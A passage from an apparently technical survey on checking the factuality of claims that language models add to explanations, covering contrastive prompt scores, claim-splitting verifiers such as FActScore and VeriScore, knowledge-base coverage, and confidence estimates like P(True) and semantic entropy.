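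Applying this to truth is an analogy, but it fits the two perplexity tests. The hand-altered assumptions were closely matched pairs, while the stories from correct and inverted tables contained different reasons in different words. The model also chose the wording of the stories, and because it writes by choosing probable words, even a bad claim comes out in fluent, familiar language. A person who makes a sentence unreasonable by swapping a word or two doesn't smooth over the result.

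Some tests avoid the problem by comparing only paired versions of the same text. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a benchmark called BrainBench, which pairs each scientific abstract with an altered version, and counts the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. An editor checking a single assumption has no second version to compare it with. The editor could write the opposite claim, but the comparison could then also reflect how common the words are, since "healthy" and "unhealthy" differ in frequency.

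### Scoring the same sentence under two prompts

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, avoid the second version by keeping the sentence fixed and changing the text before it. The model computes the probability of a claim y once after "The following statement is factually true:" and once after the same words with "false". If q₁(y) and q₀(y) are the two probabilities, the evidence for the claim is

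E(y) = log q₁(y) − log q₀(y)

The researchers divide this by the number of tokens and average it over five differently worded pairs of prompts. They then convert it to a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(E(y) + α)), where α = log(share of true claims / share of false claims)

Suppose that in "Exertion is healthy.", the word "Exertion" has a probability of 0.0001 after either prompt, while "healthy" has 0.05 after the "true" prompt and 0.01 after the "false" one. The other two tokens are equally probable after both prompts. Every token except "healthy" cancels out, so E = log(0.05/0.01)/4 = 0.40. With equal shares of true and false claims, α is 0 and the confidence is 0.60. Replacing "Exertion" with "Exercise" doesn't change the confidence if "Exercise" is also equally probable after both prompts.

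The same cancellation applies to any error that the two log-probabilities have in common. If their errors have equal averages, the same standard deviation s and a correlation ρ, and α is correct, then a root-mean-square version of the calibration error satisfies

calibration error ≤ s × √(1 − ρ) / (2√2)

With s = 1, this upper limit is 0.35 when errors are unrelated and 0.11 when their correlation is 0.9. Whether real errors are that closely correlated is an empirical question.

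Srey and colleagues tested the score on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, using models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The table gives the AUROC. For the direct question, they asked the model whether the statement was true and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

| Score | English | Hindi | Thai | Mean of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
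| Perplexity | 0.724 | 0.560 | 0.584 | 0.644 |
| Direct question | 0.744 | 0.640 | 0.628 | 0.694 |
| Contrast of two prompts | 0.778 | 0.581 | 0.601 | 0.689 |

Perplexity carries some information about truth, at least in English, but it ranks separate statements much less well than one might expect from the 89 percent on matched pairs. The contrast ranks them better than perplexity in every language and, on average, about as well as asking the model. The subtraction matters, since either log-probability alone has a mean AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.63.

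The contrast also had the lowest average calibration error, 0.115. Its lowest errors, about 0.06 in Hindi and Thai, are misleading because the scores in those languages stayed close to 0.5 on a balanced set of statements. Calibration also depends on α. With very unbalanced sets of claims and α left at zero, the error rose to about 0.4. The right α brought it as low as 0.04, but choosing that value requires knowing what share of a model's additions is true, which an editor rarely knows. Changing α does not affect the ranking.

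Part of the weakness in Hindi seems to come from difficulty accessing knowledge that the model already has. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, to assign Hindi statements the same evidence score as their English translations, without truth labels. AUROC on new Hindi statements rose from 0.570 to 0.705, compared with 0.879 in English.

The test statements were short facts about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. Reasons like the one about aggressive play are harder to call true or false, and these results don't show how well the contrast would work on them. Subtraction also doesn't correct a model's false beliefs. If a model has learned a misconception as fact, the "true" prompt makes that misconception more probable.

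### Plausible reasons in later studies

In a later paper, *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (XAI is short for explainable AI), He and Martens (2026) had models revise their explanatory stories in response to automatic feedback. They replicated the perplexity score in a pilot, but dropped it after finding only negligible differences between first drafts and revisions. This is weak evidence against the score, because the revisions were meant to correct ranks, signs and values and may not have made the assumptions any truer.

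Newer models still tended to replace odd contributions with common sense. In one student's table, a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the story described it as a disadvantage. He and Martens also tried adding a second model that gave feedback on coherence. It sometimes recommended changes that contradicted the table, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rank agreement fell from 0.905 to 0.860 over the revisions. Extraction also looks less reliable in their results than in the early test. After up to ten rounds of revision, GPT-5 still flagged nine of 100 stories, and seven of those flags were extraction mistakes, often because words such as "slightly" and "minor" left the order of importance unclear.

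Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found similar errors with unaltered tables. Five models explained unfavorable decisions, such as a refused loan or promotion. Sign agreement ranged from 98.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 71.2 percent for GPT-4o mini, and 86 percent of the sign errors presented a point in the person's favor as a reason for the decision. In one dataset, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favor. GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

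That assumption uses familiar words and may well be true of employees in general, so perplexity and a knowledge base might both miss it. But it is a false explanation of this prediction, and only a comparison with the SHAP table reveals the error. The reasons in such a story therefore have to be checked for faithfulness as well as truth.

Fluent reasons can also make a bad prediction harder to notice. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs to a forecast of household electricity use so that they showed consumption too low for winter and too high for summer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for human readers, judged whether each forecast was reliable. They recognized 30 percent of the bad forecasts from the data and SHAP values alone, but only 15 percent when they also had a story that explained the strange inputs as if they were normal.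 In a separate task, a story about the wrong week raised the judges' confidence almost as much as one about the right week, and neither significantly improved their accuracy. The study did not test people, who may react differently.

### What could confirm an assumption

He and Martens used an extraction prompt to request each assumption as a general statement "that could be fact checked later", but someone still has to decide what evidence would settle it. The sentence about fouls combines several claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

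| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The team committed many fouls | the value and average in the input table |
| The fouls lowered the predicted probability | the sign of the SHAP contribution |
| Teams with many fouls win the award less often | records of past matches |
| People in football dislike aggressive play | surveys, or published comments by players and fans |
| This dislike is why fouls count against a team | a study of how voters choose the winner |

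The first two claims can be checked against the source, and a program can test the third by counting. The fourth is the assumption itself, a generalization that has exceptions and depends on whose opinion counts, so a database of triples is a poor fit for it. Even good evidence for the fourth claim doesn't establish the fifth. Voters may dislike aggressive play and still choose a winner by goals alone, while teams that are already losing commit more fouls.

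Medicine has better material for such checks, since textbooks and clinical studies discuss causes directly. *NEURON* (2026) describes a system that uses SHAP values and retrieved text to write explanations of clinical predictions. Its explanations scored 0.79 for how well they made sense of a prediction, compared with 0.27 for the SHAP values alone. That score doesn't show that the reasons are true, but a verifier could check each one against the retrieved passages.

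For some assumptions, good evidence would support both sides. An active social life may help one student's grades and harm another's, so a check that can only return "true" or "false" would misrepresent what is known. A verifier for such claims needs a third option, "depends on the circumstances".

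## Splitting text into claims and checking them against a knowledge base

Whether people in football dislike aggressive play depends on whom one asks, but some added claims, such as where Marie Curie was born, have a definite answer that a program can look up. Most reference-based checks follow the same steps to do this. Researchers developed these methods to grade biographies and long answers that models write from memory, but they work just as well on the additions in a description of a table.

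### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a model describes the Curie table and writes "She was born in Warsaw and won the physics prize in 1903, an inspiration to us all." The program first splits the sentence into atomic claims: she was born in Warsaw, she won the physics prize in 1903, and she is an inspiration. It then rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, a step called decontextualization. "She" becomes "Marie Curie", and "the physics prize" becomes "the Nobel Prize in Physics". Next it drops claims that no evidence could settle, in this case the one about inspiration.

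For each remaining claim, the program retrieves evidence, such as the most similar passages in Wikipedia or the first ten results of a web search. The verifier then labels the claim as supported or unsupported. Finally, the program combines the labels into a score for the whole text.

When an editor checks a description of a table, the table already confirms the 1903 prize, so only the Warsaw claim needs outside evidence. The editor also has little use for an overall score, because they decide whether to keep or delete each claim separately. Most published tests of these systems measure how accurate the overall score is, and a system can get that score right while misjudging many individual claims.

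### Two ways to score a text

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the simplest score, which is the share of a text's claims that a chosen knowledge source supports. For a text y with a set of claims A and a knowledge source C,

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[C supports a]

Here |A| is the number of claims, and the term in the sum is 1 if C supports the claim a and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of f over the texts it writes, excluding prompts it declines to answer.

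The definition assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the entries in the source don't conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit the assumptions fairly well. Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people, and the scores were 42.5 percent for InstructGPT, 58.3 percent for ChatGPT and 71.5 percent for PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

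A model can get a high FActScore by writing very little. SAFE, a method from 2024 that checks claims with Google Search, therefore combined precision with recall. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted its formula. If a text contains |C| claims (C now stands for the set of claims) and the evidence supports S of them, then

P = S / |C|, R = min(S / K, 1), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is 0 if a text has no supported claims. K is the number of supported claims a text needs for full recall. Suppose K is 20. A short text with 9 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.45, so its F1@K is 0.60. A longer text with 20 supported claims out of 25 has a lower precision, 0.8, but full recall, so its F1@K is 0.89.

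This "recall" only counts claims and doesn't measure whether the text contains the facts a reader needs. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims all the tested models produced on the same kind of task, so a model's score depends on how many claims the other models produce. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 across six tasks, while a later version that wrote about half as many sentences averaged 43.5.

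Researchers still use the measure but don't always define it the same way. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, sets K to the median number of supported claims. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, compute recall from all the claims in a text, including unsupported ones. With K at 20, a text with 10 supported claims out of 25 scores 0.44 under the original formula and 0.57 under the *VeriFastScore* formula, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

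### How splitting changes the score

The score also depends on how the program splits a sentence into claims. The table shows three ways to split "Marie Curie, a physicist, was born in Kraków in 1867", in which only the city is wrong.

| Division of the sentence | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One claim | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Her profession, birthplace and birth year | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| The same three, plus "Curie is a person", "Kraków is a place" and "1867 is a year" | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |

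The trivial claims in the last row are typical of real output. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted the claim "3.2 is a number". From a sentence about a Napoleonic museum, it extracted separate claims that Longwood House is a place, a museum, one of the best such museums and one of the best in the world. Their human annotators preferred SAFE's list of claims to VeriScore's only 26 times out of 360.

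Fine splitting can also make verdicts on whole sentences less accurate. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared different splitters with the same verifier and counted a sentence as supported only if every claim in it was supported. They scored the verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported sentences, so a system can't score well by giving every sentence the same label. On single sentences by PerplexityAI, FActScore's splitting instructions produced 10.8 claims per sentence and a macro-F1 of 65.7, VeriScore's produced 2.5 claims and scored 71.6, and a splitter the researchers had trained for the task produced 2.4 claims and scored 73.2.

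Part of the reason is that each additional claim is another chance for the verifier to reject a true sentence. If a verifier recognizes 95 percent of true claims and its errors are independent, a true sentence split into three claims passes with probability 0.95³, or 86 percent. If the same sentence is split into ten claims, the probability is 60 percent.

Too little splitting has the opposite effect, because one wrong date is easy to miss in a long passage that is otherwise correct. An older system in the same comparison divided long answers by Microsoft's Copilot into fewer than two pieces on average. It recognized 94 percent of the supported answers but only 8 percent of the unsupported ones. The splitting may not be the only cause, since the system also used a different verifier.

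Splitting text into small claims can remove the context that makes them true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a splitter reduces this to the triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million), a verifier may reject it after finding the total that includes overseas departments. VeriScore keeps the sentence whole, but then a wrong year means the text gets no credit for the claim. TriQua stores the triple with qualifiers for the date and the exclusion, and scores each of the three parts separately. If only the year is wrong, the score is 2/3, and the editor can see which part to correct.

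Liu and colleagues compared the resulting scores with human scores on 157 biographies by ChatGPT. TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by about 0.08 on average and VeriScore's by about 0.09, so TriQua's practical gain is small. When they tested short claims with the evidence supplied, not splitting worked best. It scored 86.2 with their main verifier, compared with 85.9 for TriQua and 83.6 for VeriScore. An added claim such as "Curie was born in Warsaw" is already short, so an editor has no reason to split it.

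Reasons are especially hard to split into separate claims. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation doesn't show that the victory strengthened the reputation. The same problem arises with the reasons that models add to descriptions of predictions.

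### Making the check cheaper

Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people annotate each biography, which contained 26 to 41 claims on average. At that rate, the 6,500 texts in their later automatic evaluation would have cost $26,000. Automatic checking was not much cheaper at first. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 checking 400 texts with commercial models, or about $2.60 each, and then trained smaller open models to avoid the expense.

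Checking claims this way also takes time. Rajendhran and colleagues describe a typical text of 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriScore calls a model once per sentence to extract claims, then searches Google for each claim and calls a model again to judge it. These 60 calls take about 100 seconds, which is slow for an editor and impractical for a developer who wants to use the score as a reward in training.

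VeriFastScore searches for evidence on each sentence before splitting the text into claims. A small model, fine-tuned on VeriScore's output, then reads the text with all the evidence and lists the claims and their labels in a single pass. The average times in the paper add up to 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, which makes it about 4.5 times as fast, although the paper reports 6.6. The two systems ranked 12 language models almost identically (correlation 0.94), and their scores for individual texts correlated at 0.80. They agreed much less on single claims. VeriFastScore extracted the same claim with the same label in 66 percent of cases, gave the opposite label in 18 percent and missed the claim in 15 percent.

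*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extracts claims from larger chunks of text and uses the model's own confidence to judge some of them before any search. For the rest, it retrieves whole web pages instead of the short snippets in search results.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from whole sentences. The program turns each sentence into a graph whose nodes are the things the sentence mentions and whose links are the connections it states between them. If the graph is connected and no two nodes are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it judges each link separately, rewrites the uncertain ones as new claims and searches again for evidence on those claims.

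*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that manages the whole process. The model groups claims about the same person or thing, searches for evidence only when its confidence in a group is low, and writes a short memo of what it finds so that related claims can share the evidence. Smaller models learned the procedure from 1,447 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the results on texts labeled by people, except that the search counts are averages over two test sets.

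| System | Searches per text | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer (based on Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |

The scores cover only claims that a program could match with a claim on the human list, so the systems were not all judged on the same claims. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.2 on this test without search, ahead of every older system in the table. Searching therefore does not guarantee a better verdict when the rest of the pipeline is weak.

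Each of these papers reports that its own system does best. Wan and colleagues report that FaStFact agrees with human judgments better than earlier systems. When Wang and colleagues ran FaStFact with GPT-4o-mini, it made only 4.7 searches per text but returned a usable verdict for 44 percent of sentences. Their own system, ElementCheck, returned one for 81 percent. Its balanced accuracy was 64.8 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for FaStFact and 64.5 percent for VeriScore. Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones.

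A fairer comparison used 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and FaStFact had all covered. VeriScore had a balanced accuracy of 74.4 percent and ElementCheck 73.8 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The three-way task, in which systems must also separate refuted sentences from those with too little evidence, matters more to an editor. ElementCheck did better on that task but reached only 57.1 percent, where guessing would give 33 percent.

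### Verifiers that accept too much

In these tests, verifiers err mostly by accepting claims they should reject. In 2023, Min and colleagues used ChatGPT to check biographies that ChatGPT had written. Human annotators found support for 58 percent of the claims. ChatGPT accepted 90 percent from memory and 65 percent when it could read passages from Wikipedia.

In the same experiment, a smaller model combined with a second method based on word probabilities estimated the score at 58.7 percent, almost exactly the human figure, even though ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims. The smaller model happened to wrongly accept about as many claims as it wrongly rejected, so its errors canceled out in the overall score. This helps when ranking models, but not when deciding whether to delete a particular sentence.

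In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini recognized fewer unsupported sentences when it had more text to read. It recognized 16 percent with ten search results, 11 percent with twenty, and 9 percent with passages from full web pages. They suggest that the additional text was mostly noise. A second, narrower search for the parts that were still unclear raised the share to 52 percent with ten results, while the share of supported sentences that the model recognized fell from 95 to 89 percent.

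### When the knowledge base has no entry

Even a perfect verifier can judge a claim only if the program finds evidence about it. Song and colleagues asked people to compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 176 claims (55 percent) and contradicted only nine. The other 135 were inconclusive, usually because the results didn't mention part of the claim or the connection between its parts. Because contradictions were rare, the researchers merged them with the inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported". About 89 percent of the claims in that category had no evidence against them.

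Database researchers distinguish two ways to treat a missing entry. Under the closed-world assumption, the database contains every true statement of its kind, so a missing statement is false. This is reasonable for an airline's timetable, since a flight that isn't listed doesn't exist. Under the open-world assumption, the database is incomplete, so a missing statement could be true or false. Scoring every unsupported claim as an error applies the closed-world assumption to Wikipedia and the web, even though both are incomplete.

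Suppose a model adds 100 claims to a set of descriptions, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. The knowledge base covers 70 percent of each group and the verifier makes no mistakes, so it confirms 56 true claims, contradicts 14 false ones, and leaves the other 30 undecided. The table shows the results under each rule. For the AUROC, undecided claims rank below confirmed ones and above contradicted ones.

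| Treatment of "not found" | Claims flagged as false | Precision of the flags | Left undecided | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False (closed world) | 44 (20 false, 24 true) | 45% | 0 | 0.85 |
| Undecided (open world) | 14 (all false) | 100% | 30 (6 false, 24 true) | 0.96 |

The closed-world rule catches every false claim, but more than half of its flags are on true ones. Its precision is

F / (F + (1 − c) × T)

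where F and T are the numbers of false and true claims and c is the coverage. This has an awkward consequence as models improve. If 95 of the 100 claims are true and coverage stays at 70 percent, only 15 percent of the flags are on false claims. The overall score is misleading too. A FActScore for the original 100 claims would be 56 percent, although 80 percent are true, because it is the share of true claims multiplied by the coverage.

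The open-world rule marks no true claim as false, but it leaves 30 claims undecided. If the editor publishes them with the confirmed ones, the text has 86 claims, of which 6 (7 percent) are false. If the editor deletes them, the remaining 56 claims are all true, but 24 true ones are lost. Of the undecided claims, 80 percent are true, so by the earlier rule for weighing harms, publishing them is better if a false claim does less than four times as much harm as the loss of a true one. In practice the editor doesn't know that percentage and has to estimate it by researching a sample by hand.

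It is also generous to assume that the knowledge base covers true and false claims equally, because reference works seldom mention things that didn't happen. If the base still confirmed 70 percent of the true claims but contradicted only 10 percent of the false ones, the open-world rule would flag two claims and leave 42 undecided, 18 of them false. The nine contradictions among Song and colleagues' 320 claims suggest that real searches can be closer to this case.

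How strongly a missing entry counts against a claim depends on the claim. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven were marked that way because the relevant Wikipedia page didn't mention them. One was that the actress Julia Faye had a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her page didn't mention the film, and the film's page didn't mention her. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim, because such pages usually list roles and casts. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which could easily be true even though his page didn't mention it.

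This suggests a rule between the two extremes, which knowledge graph researchers call a local closed-world assumption. If the base has at least one value for a subject and a relation, the program treats the list of values as complete. It therefore rejects Kraków as Curie's birthplace if the base lists Warsaw, but leaves both cities undecided if the base lists no birthplace. The rule is safe for relations with only one value, but less so for others. If a base listed only Curie's physics prize, the program would reject the true claim that she also won the chemistry prize in 1911.

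Another remedy is to check a second source before deciding. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a method that first settles the claims it can, then rewrites the unsupported ones so that they make sense alone and searches Google for them. This raises coverage, but a search can't find unpublished information. Whether a particular patient received amoxicillin, for example, has to be checked in the patient's records, so "undecided" is the right verdict however many websites the program searches.

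### Wrong entries, ambiguous names and conflicting evidence

A knowledge base can also contain errors. In one of the 30 cases that Min and colleagues examined, a Wikipedia page was inconsistent. A table on the page of the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala listed one award for *Kick* (2014), for a first-time director, while the text mentioned "various" awards. PerplexityAI had repeated the text. One case is too few to estimate how often this happens. The sample also contained only claims that annotators had rejected, so it left out any false claims they had accepted because Wikipedia was wrong.

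Entries also go out of date, and in saved copies of a knowledge base this goes unnoticed. In 2026 Magomere and colleagues still trained their splitter with the copy of Wikipedia that Min and colleagues had used in 2023. That suited their data, biographies from the same period, but such a copy can't confirm anything that happened after it was saved. A live search solves this for current facts. A claim about something that changes, such as a population, also needs a date, which is one reason to keep qualifiers attached.

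A claim separated from its source text may no longer show whom it is about. FActScore's splitter extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The claim doesn't name him, so a search for it may return evidence about someone else. Splitters since SAFE replace such references. To do this, VeriScore's splitter reads up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after it. The problem is easier to avoid when checking descriptions of tables, because the table usually identifies the person or team.

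However, rewriting can introduce errors of its own. One passage described the difficulties of crossing a rainforest, where unpredictable weather can bring sudden storms. VeriScore extracted the claim that "navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms", which the passage did not make, and then marked it as unsupported. Liu and colleagues had two language models judge claims extracted from long answers on varied subjects. The judges found that 3 to 4 percent of VeriScore's claims did not follow from the text, compared with 1.5 to 2 percent of TriQua's.

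Sources can disagree, or only seem to. In Song and colleagues' sample, seven of the 320 claims had search results both for and against them. Rajendhran and colleagues report that such mixed evidence can flip a claim's label. Zheng and colleagues describe an apparent conflict. Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922, so pages about him mention both years, and a verifier checking the claim that he won in 1922 can easily misread them.

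ElementCheck labels a sentence with unresolved conflicts as having too little evidence, which is better than letting the verifier choose a side arbitrarily. Min and colleagues avoid this choice by defining support relative to one knowledge source that the reader trusts. This makes the score well defined, but the score then depends on which source is chosen, and errors in that source become errors in the score.

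### Wikipedia, knowledge graphs and the open web

Wikipedia is the usual choice for biographies because its articles are fairly consistent and cover many people in some detail. It works less well for obscure people. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80 percent for the best-known people in the study to 16 percent for the least known. Min and colleagues link this to how rarely such people appear in training data. Thin articles could also explain some of the drop, since a true detail about an obscure person is less likely to be on the page. Annotators can also miss support on a different page. They rejected the claim that the writer Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which his page didn't mention but the newspaper's page did.

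Wikidata, a large knowledge graph, often attaches qualifiers like TriQua's to its triples. If a claim fits one of the graph's relations, such as place of birth, the program can compare two values directly, without needing a language model to interpret a passage. The comparison is fast, and an editor can easily see why a claim failed. But the program first has to match the names and the relation correctly, since "Curie" could also mean Pierre. The graph also has no relation for many things that models add, such as the assumption about aggressive play.

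The open web covers far more, but it includes irrelevant and unreliable pages. In Song and colleagues' study, the first search result helped settle a claim 36 percent of the time, and the tenth only 13 percent. Searches usually found support for claims that resembled a sentence in an encyclopedia. They found none for a claim that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, and the researchers found no evidence for or against it even after searching extensively themselves.

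For ordinary encyclopedic subjects, the choice between Wikipedia and the web may not matter much. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a version of SAFE that retrieves passages from Wikipedia instead of searching Google. Its counts of supported claims correlated with the original's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. Because agreement was weaker on unsupported claims, which an editor would delete, an editor using only Wikipedia should search the web for those claims before deleting them.

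## Estimating truth from the model's own confidence

A language model can score any claim, even one that a knowledge base can neither confirm nor refute, because the score depends only on what the model learned in training. An editor can therefore get a score for every addition in a text. The table lists the main ways to get one. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and reading them usually requires a copy of the model.

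| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed | Extra cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | the claim and the text before it | the probability of its wording | token probabilities | none if the program saved them during writing, otherwise one pass over the claim |
| P(True) | the claim and a question about whether it is true | the probability of the answer "True" | token probabilities | one short call |
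| Stated percentage | the claim and a request for a percentage | a written number | text only | one short call |
| Agreement among repeated answers | a question that the claim answers | the share of answers that match the claim | text only | about 10 to 20 calls |
| Semantic entropy | the same question | the spread of the answers over different meanings | text only in one version, token probabilities in another | the same calls, plus comparisons between answers |
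| Classifier on activations | the model's activations | the predicted chance of a correct answer | the model's internals | almost none, after training on labeled examples |

### Probabilities and direct questions

The probability of a claim's wording reflects word choice as well as truth, as the perplexity tests showed. The problem is smaller when a program compares several possible answers to the same question. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested two scores of this kind. For an answer of L tokens,

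s_sum = log p₁ + … + log p_L, s_avg = s_sum / L

Each p is the probability of a token given the question and the tokens before it. The program then converts the scores for all the answers on the list into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence(i) = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_k)

Suppose the list contains only Warsaw and Kraków. "Warsaw" is a single token with a probability of 0.6, while "Kraków" consists of "Kra" (0.1) and "ków" (0.9). If the program sums log probabilities, it compares 0.6 with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the confidence in Warsaw is 0.87. If it averages them, it compares 0.6 with √0.09 = 0.3, and the confidence falls to 0.67. Averaging favors Kraków because its second token is easy to predict from the first. Both methods require someone to supply the list of possible answers, which an added claim in a biography doesn't include.

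A program can avoid the list by asking the model whether the claim is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called the resulting score P(True). Their prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The program reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the two options as its next token. In Phalod's version,

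P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues got better results on short answers when the prompt also included five answers the model had sampled for the same question, but sampling them adds several model calls.

Some companies return only a model's text, but an editor can still easily ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The reply is also generated text, though, and a model may write "90 percent" because people often write that. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to state its confidence in steps of 10 percent, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and switched to a classifier.

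### Asking the same question 20 times

Estimating confidence from repeated answers also requires no access to the model's probabilities. Suppose a user asks a model "Where was Marie Curie born?" 20 times, with random sampling so that the answer can vary. The model answers Warsaw 14 times, Kraków 4 times and Paris twice. The confidence in Warsaw is its share of the answers, 14/20 = 0.7, and the confidence in Kraków is 0.2.

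Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c,

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

For the 20 answers, this is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The table compares this with other possible results.

| Sizes of the groups among 20 answers | Share of the largest group | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
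| 19, 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 14, 6 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 14, 4, 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 20 groups of one | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Twenty answers are too small a sample to measure confidence precisely. A model that answers Warsaw 70 percent of the time in the long run will usually do so between 10 and 18 times out of 20, so the measured confidence could range from 0.5 to 0.9.

Before counting, the program has to decide which answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy for this purpose. An inference model reads two answers along with the question, and the program groups them only if each follows from the other. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94, while merging the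 first two gives 0.33. The grouping decisions agreed with human labels in 93 percent of cases on one dataset and 96 percent on another. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, but the program needs far fewer comparisons because it can compare each new answer with one member of each existing group.

Kuhn and colleagues computed the size of each group from token probabilities. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues also tested a version that counts the answers in each group, as in the Curie example, and it worked about as well.

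A drawback for editors is that entropy describes the question rather than the claim. If one text says Warsaw and another says Kraków, the 20 answers give both claims the same entropy of 0.80. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this when checking biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into claims and had a model write questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. For each question, they computed the entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, then averaged the results for each claim. If all three new answers are Warsaw, an original claim of Warsaw has an entropy of 0 and an original claim of Kraków has an entropy of 0.56.

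Sampling works better for checking facts with a single answer, such as a birthplace, than for checking reasons. The question "Why might many fouls lower a team's chance of an award?" has many sensible answers, so the entropy will be high even if every answer is reasonable. An advantage of P(True) here is that it scores the one reason that the text contains.

### Classifiers trained on activations

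Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a model could answer a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and gave the model an extra output, which learned to predict the share that was correct. On new trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.86. The same classifier scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on programming tasks and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. Training on all four kinds of task raised the programming score to 0.88 and the last-word score to 0.85. An engineer therefore needs labeled examples that resemble the claims to be checked. The classifier also takes only the question as input, so it gives the same score whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

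Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, trained simple classifiers to predict the semantic entropy of a model's answers, and how uncertain those answers would sound, from the model's activations on a question. This removes the need to sample answers but loses some accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, combining the two measures gave an AUROC of 0.80 on trivia questions when the researchers measured both from sampled answers, and 0.74 when the classifiers predicted them.

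The same study found that how uncertain a model sounds is a poor guide to how much its answers vary. For Llama, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on the trivia questions but only 0.05 on PopQA, a dataset with many questions about obscure subjects. Which signal worked better on PopQA depended on the model. For Llama, entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 and the tone of the answers 0.62, while for Qwen2.5 7B, entropy had 0.53 and tone 0.76. Combining the two signals gave about 0.75 for both models.

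Farquhar and colleagues made a broader comparison across 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question. The average AUROC was 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True), and 0.69 for both entropy without grouping by meaning and a classifier trained on the model's activations. The classifier did worse on questions unlike those in its training set. The models tested were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller today.

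### Why confidence tracks truth at all

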